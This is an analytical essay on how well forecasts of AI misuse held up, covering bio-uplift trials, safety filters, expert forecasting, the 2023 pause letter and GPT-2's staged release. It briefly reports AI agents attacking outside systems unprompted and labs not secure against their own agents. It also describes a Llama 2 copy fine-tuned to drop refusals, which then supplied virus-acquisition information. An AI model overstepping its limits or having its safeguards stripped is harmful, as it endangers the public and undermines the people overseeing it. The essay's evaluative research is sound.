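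The predictions were far off. The organisers had planned for success rates on the core tasks of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Both groups expected models to more than double the success rate, and both overestimated how many people would succeed without them. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift to a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so a future trial could matter a great deal.

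### Why the results disagree

A trial of computer-based tasks, published in the same month, found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, which suggests that 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not percentages. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Six of the eight benchmarks relied on the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without models.

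Anthropic's plan-writing trial, the laboratory trial and the computer trial all used models from the first eight months of 2025, and Opus 4 was available in all three. Their results must therefore differ mostly because of the tasks, participants and scoring.

A plan can earn 63% of the marks and still contain a mistake that would kill the cells or prevent the virus from being produced. Benchmark questions are also easier for a model because an expert has written them and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed must notice what went wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could offer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

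Novices also need some know-how that is hard to put into words, which biologists call *tacit knowledge*. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to handle cells. Many people took the trial as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge is a strong barrier to misuse.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so the hands-on work appeared to have stopped the others. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, often on a model's advice. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate from 21% to 41%.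 The true effect of correct advice is probably smaller than this difference, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, the models' advice caused part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the novices learned cell culture using only the internet, which surprised the organisers. But very few completed all three core tasks, so basic skills were not enough to finish the whole sequence in the time available.

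### Newer trials with trained biologists

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helps experts cause biological harm. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that people who used the model to write virology protocols averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, part of the same summary, reports that in a second trial, about planning a catastrophic attack, expert graders found no plan that both owed a lot to the model and could credibly work.

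A plan with the average 4.3 critical mistakes still fails, but the fall from 6.6 could make flawless plans much more common. If mistakes occurred independently and at random, the share of plans with none would rise tenfold, from 0.14% (e^(−6.6)) to 1.4% (e^(−4.3)). A trial with a few dozen people would probably produce no flawless plan in either case. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so these percentages are only an illustration.

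Other recent tests have no human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model had to carry out a simulated laboratory workflow by itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the polished figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work. These tests should reflect laboratory work better than exam questions do, but they don't measure how much a model helps people.

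### The precautionary safeguards of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic science training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but after testing the model it could no longer rule it out. After its previous model, Anthropic had predicted that future ones would soon approach or cross the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent later that year, for a similar reason.

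Anthropic still released Opus 4 to everyone. The main new safeguard was a set of filters, smaller language models that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed the filters at long, detailed help more than at single facts, and expected them to block some legitimate requests. It let vetted organisations apply for exemptions and offered rewards to anyone who found ways around the filters. Other measures protected the model's weights from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

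The laboratory trial was later an unusually direct test of this decision, because its participants could use Opus 4 without the filters. They gained little, which suggests that the filters prevented little harm by novices at the time. But Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after the release, and even then they could not rule out a doubling. Epoch AI considers existing tests weak evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, yet judges Anthropic's precaution largely justified. That seems right, because the filters affected few users and the possible harm was extreme. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* likewise advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because rigorous trials take too long for commercial release schedules. It recommends running a trial about every six months.

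It is less clear how well safeguards worked at the time. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% of them used Opus 4, so this result mostly applies to models without the new filters.

Anthropic has since judged that Mythos Preview probably crossed the lower threshold but did not reach a higher one, which requires a model to work at the level of a world-leading expert. In a September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic now treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. By the company's own judgement, its 2025 prediction has come true. The public evidence is weaker, because no published trial shows that a model enabled a novice to complete such work. MCNAIR urges Anthropic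 to run more trials with people and to commission independent assessments.

The filters have also become broader. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Claude Fable 5 routes a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. The original precaution was easy to defend because it had few drawbacks, but that may not be true of its successors.

The Singapore consensus by Bengio and colleagues reports steep growth in misuse of AI for cyberattacks and sexual images. For biology and chemistry, its summary describes models' abilities and weak safeguards but no attacks. Because such attacks are rare, a lack of recorded ones is weak evidence about whether models have raised the risk. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year and models had doubled it, a year without one would still be 98% likely.

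### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Since trials take months and new models arrive faster than that, Vaccaro and colleagues propose to estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is the model's score on one public benchmark, and each β is how much the predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one point. The β values would be those that best reproduce the uplift of older models in past trials. The formula also needs a constant, because a model that scores zero on every benchmark should have an uplift of about 1, not 0. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams and instruction-following tests. A developer would run a new trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit.

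To fit the formula, researchers need trials of many models on the same task, with similar participants and the same marking, and each model's score on every benchmark. They also need more models than benchmarks, or many sets of β values will fit equally well. The survey by Vaccaro and colleagues contains only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks. Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 for attack plans and 1.82 for a virus reconstruction task, so the ratio can depend as much on the task as on the model.

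Errors in the trials lead to larger errors in the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models scored 30 and 40 on a benchmark and had uplifts of 1.3 and 1.8. Extending a straight line through these points gives an uplift of 2.3 for a model that scores 50. If each measured uplift could be off by 0.3, up or down, the prediction could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2. That range includes 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk.

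The relationship between benchmark scores and uplift can also change. A formula fitted to the 2025 laboratory trial, where high scores brought little practical help, would underestimate the uplift from later models that have stopped giving the wrong advice. A formula fitted to results from written plans could overestimate uplift. Saturated benchmarks are no use for either formula, and Anthropic already considered its virology test saturated in 2025, when even its older model beat the experts. Predicting uplift from scores is most promising for minor updates to a model that researchers have already tested with people, and least reliable after a capability jump, when the new model's scores lie outside the range of every earlier trial.

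## Forecasts by experts and the 2023 call for a pause

Because there are so few trials to fit a formula to, researchers can also ask people to estimate a risk directly. Forecasters can account for things no benchmark measures, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, and they can answer before a dangerous model exists. How much weight their answers deserve depends on how accurate they were on earlier questions whose outcomes are now known.

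### How researchers collect and score forecasts

A forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no event. For a quantity such as a test score, the forecaster gives a range of values and the probability of each part. Some organisers pay forecasters for accuracy. Others survey the same panel every few months, or run tournaments in which people who disagree read and challenge one another's reasons. Most organisers report the median forecast, because individual errors partly cancel out. Many studies compare specialists with *superforecasters*, generalists who have predicted world events unusually well.

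The Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Honest forecasts also score better on average. If an event really has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says so will average 0.09, while one who says 1% to sound sure will average 0.098. A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many questions.

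Distant deadlines make the score less informative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an early report on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the forecast gets a respectable score of 0.16, even though people who say 60% by 2040 presumably don't expect the event within about a year.

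Forecasts of capability are easier to score than forecasts of harm, because a published test usually settles them within a few years. Harm also depends on whether someone uses the capability and whether defences fail, and the worst harms are so rare that forecasts of them can remain unsettled for decades.

### Forecasts of capability

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks, and professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind took part. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than predicted on only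 one benchmark, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures.

The forecasters were partly unlucky, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, and models reached that score in 2022. Some forecasters did learn from the surprise. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, his own forecasts for June 2023 and those of the forecasting site Metaculus held up well, though Hypermind's missed badly on MMLU again.

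The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI scores on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to results at least as good as those that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. A group with accurate ranges should average about 50%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four misses, so they were not independent.

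The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual members of both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Trend lines are therefore a sensible minimum standard for expert forecasts, even though progress has since outpaced the trends.

Later forecasts were closer on some benchmarks, but not on hacking:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
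|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Novices with models who complete three core laboratory tasks, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% |

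The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyzes a survey of 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend in Cybench scores. Others had expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny, but companies published them.

The same people gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological and chemical risk rating from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did, so the forecast scores 0.49. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models help non-experts. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because the question was about a company's rating and OpenAI had first applied its high-risk safeguards as a precaution. The laboratory trial in the last row tested help to novices directly, and its result is evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion.

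That trial also reversed the usual ranking of forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, virologists expected 40% of the novices with models to succeed, and superforecasters expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%, so the virologists, who knew the work best, were further off. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do in tests, but here they overestimated what people could do with the models' help. A regulator who simply moved every forecast date earlier would correct the underestimates of test performance but make the overestimates of what people can do with models worse.

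The time-horizon forecast comes from the panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such task took a skilled person 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR added its result for Claude Mythos Preview, which alone accounted for most of the increase the experts expected by December.

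Todd finds the same pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading a company leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months would have worked quite well. Company leaders have a motive to exaggerate, but they have predicted capability better than many people who have no such motive.

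### The 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The institute asked participants to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that estimate would change under 13 assumptions about what models could do.

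One assumption was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Another was that AI would enable half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
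| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The first set of safeguards would require frontier models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Together they would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the ability adds, or about nine tenths. This estimate is an opinion about safeguards that did not yet exist in that form, and it depends on attackers not having a good enough open-weight model.

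The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza virus should be much more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a written test, yet its median estimate is slightly lower. The experts may have treated the test score as a sign of many other abilities. The estimates may also be rough, since few people have practice distinguishing a probability of 1.25% from one of 1.5%. It is better to treat the fivefold increase as a rough sign that the experts expected a good deal more danger, and not as a measurement.

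*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure by a different method, using historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to produce a virus like influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends as much on how bad an epidemic would be as on how likely one is. Eleven reviewers of the report gave similar medians, but they had presumably seen its numbers.

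Most participants in the institute's study thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Safeguards planned around the participants' forecast would have started at least five years late.

If the conditional forecast was right, the estimate for 2028 should have risen towards 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 forecasters for the laboratory trial later in 2025, their median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned how little the models had helped the novices. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. It still suggests that people overestimate how much a test result will change their minds. People asked about an imagined model may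 also picture other changes that might come with it, whereas little else seemed to have changed when the real o3 arrived.

Better forecasters may not soon solve the problem of predicting a new model's dangers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Whether a model will cause harm if its developer releases it is one such question.

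Experience won't soon show which epidemic estimate is right either. It would take about 250 years without an epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1. One epidemic would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but the harm would be unacceptable. Forecasts for 2100 are even harder to test. In another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, experts worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by that year, and a sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so it gives little reason to favour either group's forecast.

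### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories described laboratories in an uncontrolled race and asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation.

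The signatories set the limit at GPT-4, an existing product, because people already knew roughly what it could do. But they did not say how to measure "more powerful". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) instead refers to models "larger than GPT-4", but size and capability are different measures. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and a developer can make a model more capable without enlarging it, through better training or software tools. A company could have obeyed a size limit and still made much of the progress that the signatories wanted to stop. The FAQ adds that the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market.

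Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture signed too, although both ran AI companies. The letter eventually collected 33,705 signatures.

The letter's critics disagreed with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that it focused on imagined future minds and neglected harm that companies were already doing. Sam Altman said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. If so, a six-month pause might have delayed OpenAI's next major model by less than six months.

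| What the signatories asked for or feared | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months | No pause followed, and companies released much stronger models |
| A government moratorium if laboratories refused | None, though governments paid more attention to AI |
| Floods of propaganda and untruth | Models can write it cheaply, but the letter set no level that would count as a flood |
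| Automation of all jobs | No large effect on total employment |
| Nonhuman minds that outsmart and replace people | AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems but has not replaced people |
| Loss of control of civilisation | This has not happened, though AI agents have attacked outside systems that nobody asked them to attack |

Wikipedia's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* credits the letter with making governments treat AI as more urgent, and notes that companies later invested heavily in infrastructure. The rows on jobs and mathematics come from Todd.

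The signatories were right that much more capable systems were coming. The rest of the letter is nearly impossible to score because it gave no dates or probabilities for the harms it described. The signatories never said that a catastrophe would follow within six months, so its absence doesn't refute them, but it does weaken the case for stopping at GPT-4 in particular. Companies trained several generations of stronger models without any of the worst outcomes described in the letter, and the incidents that most resemble a loss of control involved models far more capable than GPT-4.

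Amodei objects that researchers in 2023 had no use for the extra time. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People who still defend the letter can reply that its signatories asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them, and that setting up an auditing body does not require a deceptive model. Amodei's own first step in 2026, independent evaluators inside each company, is close to what they asked for. He also says that society needs more time for public deliberation, which was equally true in 2023.

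Amodei has the better case on technical research, but the signatories have the better case on institutions. However, six months would have been a short time to build institutions, and governments might not have used it while the models still looked harmless. A pause would have been easier to defend if it had begun with an agreed list of rules to write and ended when those rules were in force.

### Scenarios with dates

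*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives the dates that the letter lacked. It describes AI development through 2027, with figures for what models can do along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), it had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Both estimates are averages over many measures, including revenue, and the group was grading its own predictions.

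The scenario's predictions about dangerous capabilities have a mixed record. According to one summary of *AI 2027 tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the predictions, hacking ability arrived about a year early, which is consistent with the miss on Cybench. AI was speeding up research at the leading company less than the scenario had assumed, though the group attributes part of the gap to having overestimated the speed-up at the start. The scenario also had the leading company secure against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The group now doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI deserves that rating, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. Hacking ability has therefore advanced faster than the scenario predicted while security has lagged, a worse combination than the average pace of progress suggests.

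In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The older scenario's technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of harm, because how people use an ability and how well others can defend against it depend largely on politics, money and institutions.

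In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he wrote only that a swarm "could" do this, the absence of such an attack by then would not prove him wrong. To check the forecast, testers would have to judge whether any model had the ability.

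## GPT-2 and the release of open-weight models

Amodei and six others had written a much earlier warning, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It introduced the text-writing model GPT-2 in February of that year and explained why OpenAI was withholding the full version. OpenAI published the full version's weights nine months later, and anyone has been able to run it since. The prediction has therefore had seven years to come true, much longer than most warnings about a particular model.

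### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and had learned to predict the next word in a text by training on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. About half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money.

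OpenAI had good evidence of GPT-2's ability, since anyone could read the samples. It had much less evidence for its other claims, and did not estimate how much cheaper propaganda would become, who would produce it, or when. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model.

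### Nine months of staged release

At first OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted a staged release in May.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
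| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and benefits, and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1,558 million | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

Meanwhile, four research groups studied the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes their results. For a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The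 difference between the top two was not statistically significant. None of the 600 readers said they thought a machine had written what they read, although one noticed that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility ratings, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. This marginal-risk argument depends on OpenAI having already released the 774-million-parameter version. Ratings had risen more between that version and the one before it, but OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, two months before Kreps and McCain reported this comparison. The ratings also measured only whether a story seemed credible, and nobody tested whether it changed readers' opinions.

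Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. Each version quickly came to reproduce the vocabulary and arguments of its sources, with occasional lapses. The white supremacist version, for instance, produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The experiment showed that a small group could cheaply make a propaganda generator for its own cause, though not that the propaganda would recruit anyone.

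Attempts to detect machine-written text had mixed results. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which is too low for a large website. Suppose that machines write 1% of a million posts and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so 84% of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, 9% would be. The Middlebury group found a more promising approach. An existing detector missed most of the extremist text but rarely flagged human writing. If it flagged 2% of a propagandist's 500 posts, that would be ten flags on a single account, enough for an expert to look more closely.

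OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage of its own announcement and which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about the technology, and OpenAI saw none of them write any code. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, the groups it considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model.

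### Replication, criticism and the rehearsal defence

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, who later signed the 2023 pause letter, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to show that it was possible. The restriction therefore kept this kind of model from the public for about six months rather than nine. The Brown release is not known to have caused any harm. This is a fairly good test of the original warning, because the model was similar and came without safeguards.

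Some researchers had objected from the first day. Packt Hub collected tweets in which Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl observed that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from checking. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was more torn. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated that replication would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. Howard welcomed the time this gave people to prepare, but noted that a foreign government planning to influence an election could easily afford it, while many of the people defending against it could not. He was sure somebody would use the model maliciously, but wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

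Cohen made a similar argument from experience in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were then the best tools for recognising their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

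Setting a precedent was also OpenAI's main defence. Jack Clark, its policy director, told the magazine that developers of much more powerful AI would need historical examples of how to handle a risky release, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, to complete the test case. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back some of their own models in the same period, so the example did influence others. But I think the rehearsal also had a drawback, because raising an alarm over a weak model gives people a reason to disbelieve the next alarm.

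### How the prediction turned out

There is little recorded harm from GPT-2 itself. The misuses OpenAI had listed appeared years later, with stronger systems. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that over three months it had disrupted five covert propaganda operations that used its newer hosted models. They were run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and none had gained a noticeably larger audience from using the models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 sites of largely machine-written articles in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later.

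OpenAI therefore predicted the kinds of misuse correctly but was wrong about how soon they would matter, though its forecast gave no dates or probabilities to check this against. The nine-month delay could not have prevented harm that came with other models four years later. At best it gave people time to prepare, but the most obvious preparation, reliable detection of machine-written text, was not ready when the delay ended.

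The deeper fear was that machines would change people's minds on a large scale, and experiments have now measured part of that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The table gives the shift in opinion compared with that group. The coached debaters took part in a second experiment, in which the AI did slightly better than in the first.

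| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000, but they could not write as much as the AI. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while theirs averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen,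 Kalla and Le, 2026), a study with 19,145 participants, found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to covert propaganda. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

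These results are consistent with each other if persuasion depends on attention. Participants in the British experiment were paid to have a conversation and spent a median of 14 minutes on it. Someone scrolling past a fake news story gives it a few seconds, however easy the story was to produce. The 2019 warning was mostly about easily produced text that people would come across in passing, which seems to be less persuasive than a long conversation with a chatbot they already consult. GPT-2 could not have held such a conversation.

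### Predictions about Llama and DeepSeek

GPT-2's final release made a disputed model permanently available to the public, and the same dispute has recurred with each more capable open-weight model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta that people could use the model for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations.

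*Will releasing the weights of future large language models…*, a paper by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, made a more alarming prediction, based on an exercise with LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Volunteers tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using both the ordinary model and a copy trained not to refuse. The ordinary model usually refused, while the altered copy gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. The paper concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developer had safeguarded the models. The finding that training can remove refusals has held up. The claim about pandemic agents is much weaker, because no control group tried the same task with only a search engine, and because obtaining a virus takes much more than written information, as the later laboratory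 trial showed.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out future restrictions, and it recommended that the government collect evidence, keep comparing it with agreed warning signs and prepare to act. That was a sensible position on the evidence of 2024, but a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may get it from a model that people have already downloaded.

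When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei said it had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's test of whether models give out dangerous biological information. He did not consider it dangerous yet but thought such models might become dangerous later that year or the next. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* judged a later model, V3.2, unlikely to be dangerous either, and found few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models beyond some reported cyberattacks.

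Another forecast was that the Chinese government would eventually force companies to close their models. Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had speculated about this since R1, but that open releases had continued.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

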